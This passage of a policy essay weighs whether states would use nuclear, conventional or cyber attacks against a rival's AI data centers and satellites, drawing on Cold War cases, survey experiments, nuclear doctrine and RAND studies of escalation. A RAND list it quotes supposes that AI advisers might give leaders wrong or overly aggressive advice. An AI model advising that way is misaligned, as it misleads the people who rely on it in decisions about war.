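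So far, orbital data center projects are mostly permits, investments and small tests, and no company is known to have trained a frontier model in orbit. Wainscott-Sargent (2026) reports in *Are Orbital Data Centers the Next Frontier of AI Infrastructure?* that experts are still debating whether the idea is a real opportunity or hype. An attacker in late 2026 would gain almost nothing by destroying the AI chips already in space.

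### One large platform or thousands of satellites

If orbital data centers grow, their design will largely determine how easily conventional weapons could stop them. Starcloud has proposed a five-gigawatt platform with solar and cooling panels about four kilometers across. Something that large on a predictable path would be very easy to hit. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a non-nuclear missile. One hit might not destroy the whole platform, but it could cripple the power or cooling and scatter debris through the rest. *p* conventional against such a target would probably be high for any of those four states.

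SpaceX's plan would be much harder to stop with missiles. Orbital has also chosen a network of small satellites over one large structure (Tarre, 2026, *Orbital raises USD $5 million for AI compute satellites*). If each satellite provided 100 kilowatts of computing power, a one-gigawatt data center would need 10,000 satellites, and destroying 90 percent of them would take at least 9,000 interceptors. No state is known to have close to that many, and each interceptor might cost more than the satellite it destroyed. Debris from the first hits would destroy some other satellites, but perhaps only over years, and it would threaten every country's spacecraft in similar orbits.

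A nuclear explosion could damage many of those satellites at once. On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometers above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The pulse knocked out 36 strings of streetlights and set off burglar alarms in Hawaii, about 900 miles away. The EMP Commission counted 21 satellites that were in orbit at the time or were launched in the following weeks. Radiation ended or compromised the missions of eight, and the fate of the other 13 is not public.

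X-rays from the explosion can damage some of the satellites in direct view of it, but the commission put the chance that a given satellite would be in view at only 5 to 20 percent. The larger danger comes from electrons released by the explosion, which the Earth's magnetic field traps in a belt around the planet. Satellites pass through this belt repeatedly, and each pass adds to the radiation dose in their electronics. Replacements launched soon afterward would have to fly through it too.

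The radiation could take months to disable satellites. The commission modeled how long two kinds of satellite at altitudes of 700 to 800 kilometers would last after various explosions. They failed after 10 to 200 days in the 100-kiloton cases, and within about five hours after explosions of 4.5 to 5 megatons. The commission warned that its estimates of the trapped radiation could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A developer could also add shielding, though every kilogram would add to the launch cost.

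An attack in space would therefore be a poor way to stop an AI project within hours, unless the attacker used a very large weapon. It could still cause a long delay if most of the rival's chips were in the affected orbits and the rival could not safely replace them.

Cyber sabotage may be the closest non-nuclear equivalent. Thousands of satellites of the same design probably run the same software, so one flaw could affect them all. In February 2022, on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of Viasat satellite modems across Europe. The satellite itself kept working, and Viasat replaced many of the modems. An attacker could also strike the ground stations that control the satellites and receive their results, or the launch sites for new ones. Both are ordinary targets for conventional weapons, although a large network might have too many ground stations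 to destroy quickly.

The main drawback of a nuclear explosion in space is that it would damage satellites regardless of which country owned them. China has launched computing satellites, and it depends on other satellites for communications, navigation and military intelligence. In the commission's largest low-latitude case, radiation would probably kill the astronauts on the International Space Station within hours. The crew of China's space station would face a similar danger. A state with few satellites would have less to lose, which may be part of the appeal for Russia. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which Moscow denied.

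Nuclear weapons would therefore have a clearer advantage over conventional ones against thousands of computing satellites than against almost any target on the ground. But the rival would first have to put most of its compute into orbit, which would take thousands of launches that the attacker could see. The attacker would have years to find flaws in the satellites' software or prepare strikes on the launch sites.

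## Do leaders turn to nuclear weapons when conventional ones would do less?

Nuclear weapons would do more than conventional ones against a deeply buried site or thousands of satellites, but a government might still refuse to use them. Nobody is known to have attacked an AI project to stop it, so the closest evidence comes from governments that wanted to stop a rival's nuclear weapons program. In at least three cases, officials reportedly discussed or hinted at using nuclear weapons to do so.

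### The United States and China, 1963–64

President Kennedy thought China's first nuclear test might prove to be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct how his administration considered responding. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to make China sign a ban on nuclear tests. The list included sabotage by Taiwan's forces, a naval blockade, conventional air attacks on nuclear sites, and a tactical nuclear weapon against one selected target. Even the acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, who had directed the firebombing of Japan, called overt force "unrealistic", partly because China might sign the ban and then break it.

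Nuclear weapons came up again that December, after the chiefs had finished a plan, requested by a Pentagon official, for a conventional air attack on China's nuclear facilities. The plan required many bomber flights, and Burr and Richelson think this probably led the chiefs to propose studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. They add that the proposal undoubtedly went nowhere. As in the earlier example of 30 data centers, nuclear weapons were attractive because the attacker would need fewer of them than conventional ones.

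The State Department planner Robert Johnson completed a study of possible attacks on China's nuclear facilities in April 1964. He doubted that the United States knew where all the targets were. He expected an attack to delay China's program by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defenses. China might also have retaliated against Taiwan or American bases. A nuclear attack would have had the same drawbacks and probably done more political damage.

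Johnson was right to doubt the intelligence. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they wrongly believed that a plant at Baotou contained a plutonium reactor. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that analysts thought was behind schedule. If the United States had destroyed only Baotou, with either conventional or nuclear weapons, it would have missed the source of the bomb's fuel.

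In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson agreed with his advisers that letting China test a bomb was better than attacking without provocation. The Soviet Union had refused to help, and an American election was weeks away. Robert Johnson had also argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. In the earlier inequality, his argument lowered *B*, the value of stopping China, so there was less reason to attack with any weapon.

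### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. According to Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), Moscow responded by offering talks while hinting at a nuclear attack. Soviet radio broadcasts in Mandarin described the power of Soviet nuclear rockets. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations.

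It is unclear how seriously Soviet leaders considered a nuclear attack on China. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet official who later defected, claimed that the defense minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use multi-megaton weapons to end the Chinese threat for good. By Shevchenko's account, Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, replied that a massive attack would mean world war, while a few nuclear weapons would hardly destroy a country of China's size. Gerson found no evidence that Moscow seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, but some evidence that it may have thought harder about a conventional one. The CIA also considered a conventional air strike the most attractive of Moscow's military options.

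The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range nuclear missiles at the time. Chinese leaders doubted that these would deter anyone and threatened a long ground war instead. Soviet leaders feared an invasion by millions of Chinese and could not be sure of destroying every Chinese nuclear weapon in a first strike. Either a conventional or a nuclear attack would have carried both risks. Moscow also got the talks it had asked for, so it had less reason to attack.

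### The United States and Natanz, 2006

The third case most resembles Fordow. Hersh reported in *The Iran Plans* (2006) that the Pentagon had given the White House a plan that included using a B61-11, the nuclear penetrator described earlier, against Iran's underground sites. One target was the enrichment plant at Natanz, which had rooms about 75 feet (23 meters) below the surface. According to Hersh, the United States could not be certain of destroying them with its conventional weapons.

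According to Hersh's sources, American planners considered a nuclear weapon because they wanted to destroy Iran's underground sites completely and knew too little about the layout to be sure of disabling them by hitting a few weak points. A former intelligence official told Hersh that nuclear specialists thought every other option "would leave a gap". But a former defense official thought limited conventional bombing could slow Iran's program, and that the United States could repeat it if necessary. The case for a nuclear weapon therefore depended on wanting to destroy the sites completely rather than delay the program.

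Hersh reported that the Joint Chiefs tried to remove the nuclear option and that some officers talked of resigning over it. According to OpEdNews' *Bush Wants Wider War* (2006), he later wrote that by late April the chiefs had persuaded the White House that a nuclear attack on Natanz was politically unacceptable.

All of this rests on anonymous sources. WBUR (2006) reported that President Bush called the first article "wild speculation", and Arms Control Wonk's *We Are Not Going to Nuke Iran* (2006) was openly skeptical. Military staffs also draw up many plans that no leader intends to carry out. If Hersh was right, the officers who best understood the weapons were among the most opposed to using them.

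The United States later attacked Natanz with Stuxnet and then, on the same night it struck Fordow, with conventional penetrators. By then, conventional bombs could do more of what planners had once considered using nuclear bombs for.

### The attacks that took place

The three cases could be misleading, because historians and reporters pick out the most dramatic plans. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann describes the main cases in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* and counts more than a dozen attacks. The attackers used commandos, saboteurs, bombers and cruise missiles, but never a nuclear weapon.

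Some of these attackers, such as Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, had no nuclear weapons. But Israel had them when it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and so did the United States and Britain when they attacked Iraqi sites in the 1990s.

When a conventional attack did too little, the usual response was another conventional attack. In the Second World War, before anyone had a nuclear weapon, British commandos failed to destroy a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear program. The Allies later bombed the plant, and Germany lost a few months' production. Saboteurs then sank a ferry carrying heavy water. In 1991 many American bombs missed their targets in Iraq, and the United States did not know about some of the sites. Two years later it fired Tomahawk missiles at an enrichment plant that had survived the war largely intact.

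This restraint about nuclear weapons does not seem to come from a general reluctance to take risks. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not generally deter states from attacking nuclear programs, and that states would accept serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. Fuhrmann's case histories are less clear-cut, since he thinks the expected military consequences helped keep the United States from bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994. Attacks on nuclear programs may also be getting more common. A newer dataset covering 1942 to 2023, which Horschig describes in *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye*, shows a rising trend.

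The record is weaker evidence about an attack on a great power's AI project. Most of the targets belonged to states that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and several of those states had only one or two important sites. An attacker whose first strike failed could try again. A state that expected its rival to build a superintelligence within months might not think it had time for a second attempt.

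### What happens when the nuclear option works better

There are few historical cases in which the weapons differed only in effectiveness. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino therefore ran an experiment, published in 2013 as *Atomic Aversion*. The polling company YouGov showed a representative sample of roughly 750 Americans a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. In the story, the American military had compared a conventional missile attack on the laboratory with a nuclear one. Either attack would destroy the laboratory and kill about 1,000 civilians.

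Each person read a randomly assigned version of the story, in which the conventional attack had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance of success and the nuclear attack always had a 90 percent chance. When the two were equally effective, about 19 percent of people preferred the nuclear attack. More than a third preferred it when the conventional chance was 70 percent, and about 51 percent did when it was 45 percent. Many more people said they would approve of a nuclear attack if the government had already decided on one.

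The experiment tests the earlier inequality almost directly, because it varied *p* conventional while holding *p* nuclear and the number of deaths constant. As the gap between the two probabilities grew from zero to 0.45, support for the nuclear option rose by about 32 percentage points. At the largest gap, half the public still refused the nuclear option, even though it was twice as likely to work and failure would leave a terrorist group with a nuclear bomb.

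Later surveys found similar results in other settings. In 2017 Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which invading Iran would kill 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60 percent said they would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city instead, even if it killed two million civilians. In 2022, with Janina Dill, they reported that support for nuclear use in Britain, France and Israel also depended on the military advantage it offered, and that Israelis were the most willing to support it. But Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found in 2021 that support fell when people read more about what a nuclear strike would do to its victims.

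These surveys are poor evidence about leaders. The respondents answered in minutes, risked nothing and did not have to deal with allies or generals. Al-Qaeda, unlike China, could not fire nuclear missiles back at the United States. The equal death tolls also made the nuclear option look better than it often would in practice, since a nuclear explosion near a town would usually kill far more people than a precise conventional strike.

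War games come closer to showing how officials behave. Reid Pauly studied records of 26 games that American officials and experts played between 1958 and 1972, and found that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. A more recent RUSI essay, Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, suggests when that reluctance might give way. Keay used AI language models to simulate future wars between the United States and its rivals. The first nuclear use tended to come when one side was about to lose a regional war by conventional means, well before the state itself was in danger. He reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players.

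Keay gave the AI models military doctrine, past cases and lessons from earlier war games, so their results are not independent evidence. The results also concern defeat on the battlefield. A losing government might use a nuclear weapon to stop an advancing fleet, but that does not mean it would use one on a data center whose loss would not affect the battle.

### Taboo or calculation?

Scholars have two main explanations for why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argues that leaders came to see nuclear use as morally wrong, not just unwise. She points out that the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, even though North Vietnam could not have retaliated in kind. As early as 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained that moral objections to the weapons were limiting how the United States could use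 them.

The other explanation is that leaders have judged that the disadvantages of using nuclear weapons would outweigh the benefits. T. V. Paul, who prefers the term "tradition of non-use", stresses that using them would damage a state's reputation and set a precedent for others. The 2013 experiment gives this view some support, because people who opposed the nuclear attack seemed to worry mainly that it would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

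The three cases give mixed evidence of a taboo against using nuclear weapons. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs seem to have proposed a nuclear attack as a practical solution to a shortage of aircraft, which does not suggest a strong taboo. The officers who reportedly considered resigning in 2006 are better evidence of one. The White House reportedly called an attack politically unacceptable, which could reflect either moral shame or fear of how others would react.

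Both explanations predict that leaders will not use a nuclear weapon on a frontier data center if it is in an ordinary building within range of conventional weapons. Leaders who feel a taboo will not use one on a civilian building, and leaders who calculate the consequences will see that missiles or drones could do nearly the same damage without harming their reputation. The closest equivalent in the experiment is the version where both kinds of attack had equal chances of success, and about four out of five people in it did not prefer the nuclear attack.

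The explanations lead to different predictions when conventional weapons would do much less than nuclear ones, as against a site 150 meters underground or thousands of satellites. A strong taboo would still prevent nuclear use. Without one, a government might decide that the gain was worth the damage to its reputation, particularly if it expected the winner of the AI race to determine how much anyone's reputation mattered. If leaders do weigh gains against losses in this way, a rival that buries its data centers to protect them from conventional bombs also removes one of the reasons not to use nuclear weapons against them.

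### Using a nuclear weapon to show resolve

One good objection to comparing weapons by the damage they do is that a state might use a nuclear weapon to frighten the rival's government into stopping. Thomas Schelling, an economist who advised the American government on nuclear strategy, argued similarly during the Berlin crisis of 1961 that if the West used nuclear weapons in a conflict over Berlin, it should choose targets mainly for their effect on Soviet leaders rather than for the damage. On this view, a conventional bomb that destroyed the same building would not be a substitute, because it would not show that the attacker was ready for nuclear war.

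The argument fits AI projects fairly well. Destroying one data center would not stop a great power, so the attacker would need to make its government give up. Striking a remote data center with a small staff would also kill fewer people than striking a city. For example, if *B* is 100 and destroying one site has a 0.2 chance of making the rival stop with a conventional bomb but a 0.5 chance with a nuclear one, the nuclear weapon adds 30 even though the physical damage is the same.

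But the attacker could send the message with smaller losses to itself, for example by making a nuclear threat. If success is worth 100 to the attacker, a threat with a 0.3 chance of working and losses of 5 is worth 0.3 × 100 − 5, or 25. A nuclear strike with a 0.5 chance of working would be worth more only if the attacker's losses, including those from retaliation, were below 25. A nuclear-armed rival could easily make those losses many times higher.

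In 1969 a Soviet threat worked without a nuclear explosion. China ignored the Soviet radio broadcasts in March and took the danger seriously only after 27 August, when the CIA's director told reporters that Moscow had been asking other governments how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. About two weeks later China agreed to meet the Soviet premier. Gerson calls this a rare case of nuclear threats compelling a state to act. He thinks the private questions were more convincing than the public threats, because a state would be unlikely to raise such a plan with others unless it meant to carry it out.

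However, the threat achieved less than an attacker of AI projects would want. China agreed to talk about the border but kept its nuclear weapons and tested two more that September. American signals to Iran were no more effective. Hersh reported that Navy aircraft had been practicing nuclear bombing runs within range of Iranian radar since the summer of 2005. In April 2006, Iran announced that it had enriched uranium. Threats may therefore persuade a rival to negotiate without making it abandon a program it considers vital.

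A threat can also frighten a rival too much. Chinese leaders suspected that the 1969 talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By mid-October Mao Zedong and other leaders had left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only such alert Gerson records. A nuclear strike would presumably cause more panic than a threat, so it would be even harder to control how the rival understood the message.

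A government whose threats had failed could still try other signals before using a nuclear weapon on a rival. It could put its nuclear forces on alert, hold a nuclear test or fire an unarmed long-range missile. It could also destroy one data center with conventional weapons. A bluffing government would be unlikely to try something as dangerous as an open attack on Chinese or American soil, so the rival should take such an attack seriously.

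Repeated threats can lose their force. Russia issued many nuclear threats after invading Ukraine in 2022, and Western countries kept sending weapons, though sometimes more slowly than Ukraine wanted. A government in that position might decide that only a nuclear explosion would convince anyone. Russia instead fired the Oreshnik, a missile that can carry nuclear warheads, without a nuclear warhead.

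The argument from resolve is strongest for a state like North Korea, which has few conventional ways to hurt the United States and whose threats many people discount. But even North Korea could begin with a nuclear explosion that killed nobody. In 2017 its foreign minister suggested it might test a hydrogen bomb over the Pacific. No country has exploded a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1980, so such a test would show that North Korea was willing to break with decades of restraint. The test would also be much less likely than a strike on Texas to bring nuclear retaliation.

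## Could a conventional or cyber attack lead to nuclear war anyway?

A government that would never use nuclear weapons to attack an AI project could still end up in a nuclear war over that project. It might bomb or hack a rival's data centers, the rival might retaliate, and the fighting might escalate until one side used nuclear weapons for reasons that had little to do with AI.

### Why substitutes could raise the risk

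Conventional missiles, drones and hacking make a deliberate nuclear attack on AI sites less likely, because they can usually do most of the same damage with less severe consequences. But leaders who would refuse to launch a nuclear strike might approve a cyberattack or a small cruise missile strike, and either could escalate to nuclear war.

Suppose two great powers go through 100 crises over AI. If nuclear weapons were the only means of attack, the more frightened government might attack in one of them. If it also had conventional missiles, it might attack in 20, always with those missiles. If one in ten of those attacks led to nuclear war, there would be two nuclear wars instead of one. In this invented example, having conventional missiles lowers the risk only if fewer than one attack in 20 leads to nuclear war. Cyberattacks could be even more frequent and still be safer. If the government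 hacked its rival in 40 crises and one attack in 100 led to nuclear war, the expected number of nuclear wars would be 0.4.

### From an attack on data centers to nuclear use

Nuclear-armed rivals have nearly always avoided attacking each other's homelands, but a strike on data centers in Texas or Inner Mongolia would do exactly that. Delaney warns that the victim may see an attack as more serious than the attacker intended, because AI infrastructure is so closely tied to a country's economic and military power. For example, the attacker might think it had hit a research project when the victim had lost computers that its banks and armed forces relied on.

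The victim would probably retaliate, and not only against AI sites. Karl Mueller of RAND explains why in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An attack by missiles or hackers would put few of the attacker's troops in danger, so the victim could punish the attacker only by hitting its country. Destroying the attacker's data centers might not be enough, because a state that was losing the AI race might gladly sacrifice its own AI sector to ruin its rival's. The victim would therefore have to threaten something the attacker valued more.

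Both sides would also have military reasons to attack more kinds of targets. The victim would want to destroy the bases, ships and launchers used in the attack, to prevent another one. The attacker would want to destroy the radars and air defenses that protected the remaining AI sites. Some of these targets might also have nuclear roles. For example, an American attack on China's conventional forces could destroy DF-26 launchers that were part of China's nuclear arsenal.

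A government that was losing radars, command posts and launchers might fear that its enemy was trying to destroy its nuclear weapons. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued in 2017 that a conventional American campaign against China in a war over Taiwan could create this fear even if the United States had no such aim. China has far more nuclear weapons now than it did then, which should make its leaders less afraid of losing them all. But they would be judging the danger during a war, with some of their sensors destroyed.

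Either side might be the first to use a nuclear weapon. The victim might explode one to force the attacker to stop. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a nuclear state can answer any sufficiently serious threat by raising the risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons. The attacker might also turn to nuclear weapons if its conventional strikes failed to stop the rival's AI project. Once the two countries are bombing each other, either one may have less to lose by using nuclear weapons than it did in peacetime.

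Leaders might have little time to think at any of these stages. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that people under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, but had time to reject them. Maneuvering missiles that evade sensors could cut the time leaders have to judge an incoming attack from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

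None of these steps is inevitable. If retaliation, wider targeting, fear for nuclear forces and nuclear use each had a 50 percent chance of following from the step before, the original attack would lead to nuclear use about 6 percent of the time. The figure would be under 1 percent with a 30 percent chance at each step, and 24 percent with a 70 percent chance. Nobody knows the real chances, and the overall risk depends heavily on them.

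### Shared networks and power supplies

An attack on AI sites could make a government fear for its nuclear forces much sooner if the sites and the forces depend on the same systems, a problem strategists call entanglement. American leaders detect attacks and send orders to their nuclear forces through more than 250 systems on the ground, in space, in the air and under the sea, known together as nuclear command, control and communications. Iskander Rehman, who gives this figure in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that technology from private AI companies is increasingly interwoven with these systems.

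It is unclear how far this has gone. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 only that the military would use AI in a "tailored" way to help people understand a situation and decide faster. AI Frontiers argues that governments are very unlikely to let AI make nuclear decisions, and cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved such decisions. That doesn't rule out Rehman's concern, because even if AI can't launch a missile, losing software that sorts radar data could leave the people who can with worse information.

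A simpler problem is that AI campuses and military sites may share electricity and data links. Suppose an attacker cuts the power to an AI campus on the same regional grid as a military communications center. Backup generators should keep the center working, but for a few minutes its officers might see a power failure, broken data links and reports of explosions. They would expect to see the same things if an enemy were disabling nuclear command before a first strike.

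Cyber sabotage can be just as confusing. If a cloud company serves both an AI developer and the armed forces, defenders who find an intruder in its network before any damage is done might be unable to tell whether the intruder came to spy on the military, spoil a training run or block nuclear orders.

Rehman warns that even a slight loss of confidence in a state's ability to launch its weapons could be destabilizing. This would be most dangerous where retaliation is partly automatic. Russia reportedly still has a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, which can pass launch authority to lower levels if an attack cuts off the leadership. In 2022 North Korea said it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

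Rehman suggests that nuclear powers might come to treat AI connected to their nuclear systems as off limits to tampering. An attacker could respect that limit only by knowing which models and data centers were connected, and governments have good reason to keep that secret.

The United States and Russia designed their nuclear command systems to work even during a nuclear war, so losing a few data centers should not disable them. Entanglement is therefore most dangerous when a power failure or intrusion coincides with other signs of a nuclear attack, such as incoming missiles that might carry nuclear warheads.

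### What nuclear powers say about non-nuclear attacks

The United States has never promised to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, the Pentagon said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a major non-nuclear attack, such as one on civilian infrastructure or nuclear command. The 2022 review dropped these examples but kept the option for a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with very serious consequences.

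A missile attack that destroyed dozens of American data centers could fall within either version of the policy, but a cyberattack that interrupted one training run almost certainly would not. The policy is deliberately vague about attacks between those extremes. Rehman points out that the United States has not declared whether its nuclear umbrella would cover its most important computing sites in a war.

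President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's current nuclear policy, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2024), on 19 November 2024. Under it, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Since 2010 the standard had been a threat to "the very existence" of the Russian state, according to Kacprzyk's *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (2024). Putin had previewed the change in September 2024, after a year-long review described in Liang and Mutalov's *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* (2024).

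Russia lists two other conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons that could apply to an attack on AI sites. One is an attack on state or military infrastructure that would disrupt its nuclear response. The other is reliable information that an enemy has launched large numbers of aircraft, missiles or drones and they have crossed the Russian border. Taken literally, the second condition could cover many of Ukraine's drone attacks, but Russia has not answered any of them with a nuclear weapon. The list is therefore a poor guide to when Russia will use one.

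China's stated policy is the most restrictive of the three. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from its State Council Information Office, repeats China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls this the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in about 20 years. Under that promise, China would not use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on its data centers, however bad the damage.

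American officials doubt that China would keep its no-first-use promise in every case. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military judged that China would probably consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack that threatened its nuclear forces or their command, or had effects close to those of a nuclear strike. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that American intelligence agencies believe China has put missiles in about a third of the silos at its new bases. That buildup is consistent with a no-first-use policy, since a country that plans only to retaliate still needs missiles that can survive an attack, but it gives an enemy more nuclear targets to worry about in a war.

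China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, which could somewhat reassure an American government planning to strike Chinese AI sites. The United States has made no such pledge. Whichever country attacked, it could not safely assume that the other would follow its written policy after losing the project it valued most.

### Ukraine's attacks on Russia since 2022

Ukraine has tested Russia's nuclear threshold many times. In December 2022 its drones hit air bases that housed Russian strategic bombers. In May 2024 they struck radars that Russia uses to detect incoming nuclear missiles, which reportedly worried American officials. That August, Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months. In November Ukraine fired American-made ballistic missiles into Russia on the same day that Putin approved the new doctrine. In June 2025 Ukraine's smuggled drones destroyed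 some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and in October 2026 its strikes shut down three Yandex data centers.

Russia retaliated each time with conventional weapons. This is strong evidence that an attack on a nuclear power's homeland, or even on part of its nuclear forces, won't necessarily bring a nuclear reply. Some of the targets were more closely connected to Russia's nuclear deterrent than most AI data centers would be.

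Although Russia did not use nuclear weapons, the risk was not necessarily low throughout. Bob Woodward reported in his 2024 book *War* that in autumn 2022 American intelligence saw a chance of up to 50 percent that Russia would use a tactical nuclear weapon to avoid heavy battlefield losses. At that point, American officials worried most about a collapse of Russian forces inside Ukraine, rather than an attack on Russian soil.

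Russia also had reasons for restraint that might be missing in a conflict over AI. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and no way to destroy most of Russia's. Russia could keep bombing Ukraine with missiles and drones. China, whose support Russia needed, had publicly opposed nuclear use. If the United States attacked Chinese AI sites, China would face an enemy with thousands of nuclear warheads and conventional weapons that could hit some of China's nuclear forces.

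### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan is a closer precedent in one respect, because both have nuclear weapons. On 7 May 2025 India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir that it described as terrorist camps. It was responding to an attack in Indian-controlled Kashmir that had killed 26 people. Over the next three days the two countries attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones.

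On 10 May India struck several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the arsenal, but the defense minister then denied that a meeting was scheduled. A Pakistani government adviser later said that officers had only about 30 seconds to judge whether a missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. The two governments agreed to a ceasefire that day, with American involvement.

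The fighting quickly passed through several of the stages described above. An attack on the homeland brought retaliation, the targets expanded from alleged camps to air bases, and within four days a missile had hit a base near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters. The fighting then stopped, which shows that leaders can halt escalation even at a late stage.

India and Pakistan could stop partly because neither government needed much more from the fighting. India could say it had punished the people behind the April attack, and Pakistan could say it had shot down Indian aircraft. A state that attacked an AI project because it feared for its survival would have more trouble declaring victory. If the project survived, the attacker would have the same reason to strike again. The state under attack might also see the project as its best hope of winning the war, and so refuse a ceasefire that required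 it to halt the project.

There are also too few such crises to show that the risk is small. If each crisis had a 10 percent chance of nuclear use, ten in a row would still end without it about 35 percent of the time.

### Would AI cause a major war?

RAND researchers have done much of the published work on this question, and most of them think the answer is probably no. RAND summarizes *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), in which Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak consider how AI might contribute to war:

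- A state might gain an advantage from AI and see an opportunity for aggression.
- A state might attack to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage.
- AI might make war seem cheaper in lives and money.
- Leaders might start a conflict abroad to distract from upheaval that AI had caused at home.
- Military AI might take actions that nobody intended.
- AI advisers might give leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice.

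Burdette and colleagues conclude that none of these is likely to start a major war directly. Leaders usually try to keep crises under control, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and international institutions reduce the risk further. These restraints have worked for decades, but a leader who expected to lose everything might disregard them.

Fearon goes further and doubts that AI could give a state enough power to justify that fear. To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would have to find and destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons in an operation it could never properly rehearse. The rival could respond with decoys, other ways of delivering its weapons, and command systems disconnected from outside networks. If Fearon is right, an attack on an AI project would risk nuclear war to prevent a danger that nuclear weapons already limit, though Mueller notes that leaders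 might believe otherwise.

RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a version of Burdette and Demelash's study, finds that a state is relatively more likely to attack preventively to keep a monopoly on AGI it already has than to stop a rival from gaining one. The attacker would then be the leader, currently most likely the United States, which also has the better long-range conventional weapons, so it would have little need of nuclear weapons for the attack itself. The nuclear danger would come from China's response, particularly if American forces also hit Chinese missile bases.

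Mueller thinks wars between great powers are the easiest to deter, because everyone can see how destructive they would be. He is more concerned about small or hidden attacks, which look safer and can grow into larger conflicts. Nuclear arsenals probably discourage missile attacks big enough to cripple American AI. But he thinks there must be some level of attack below which a nuclear response is very unlikely, and neither side can be certain where that level is, so an attacker might wrongly believe its attack was below it.

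Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, objects to MAIM partly on these grounds. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A smaller conventional attack could still cause a useful delay. But if he is right, a government that set out to destroy a rival's whole AI sector might find, after starting a war, that it could not do so with conventional weapons. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned earlier that MAIM could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for any reason to strike.

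### Proposals to limit escalation

MAIM's supporters have proposed ways to keep sabotage from turning into war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building large AI data centers in remote areas, much as the Cold War powers put missile silos away from big cities. An attack would then kill fewer people, and the victim would face less pressure to respond with force. Delaney adds that people who favor MAIM should want these sites to be separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure. That would also make an attack on AI less likely to be mistaken for an attack on nuclear command.

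The drawback is that attackers would have fewer moral qualms about striking remote data centers. Mueller suggests that placing them near civilians might deter an enemy by making escalation seem more likely. But this would endanger those civilians, and it would fail badly if the enemy attacked anyway. Remote siting is better if attacks are likely whatever the owner does. But if it halved the chance that each attack would lead to nuclear war and tripled the number of attacks, the total risk of nuclear war would rise by half. A sensible compromise might be to separate AI sites from military systems, which reduces confusion without making an attack seem harmless.

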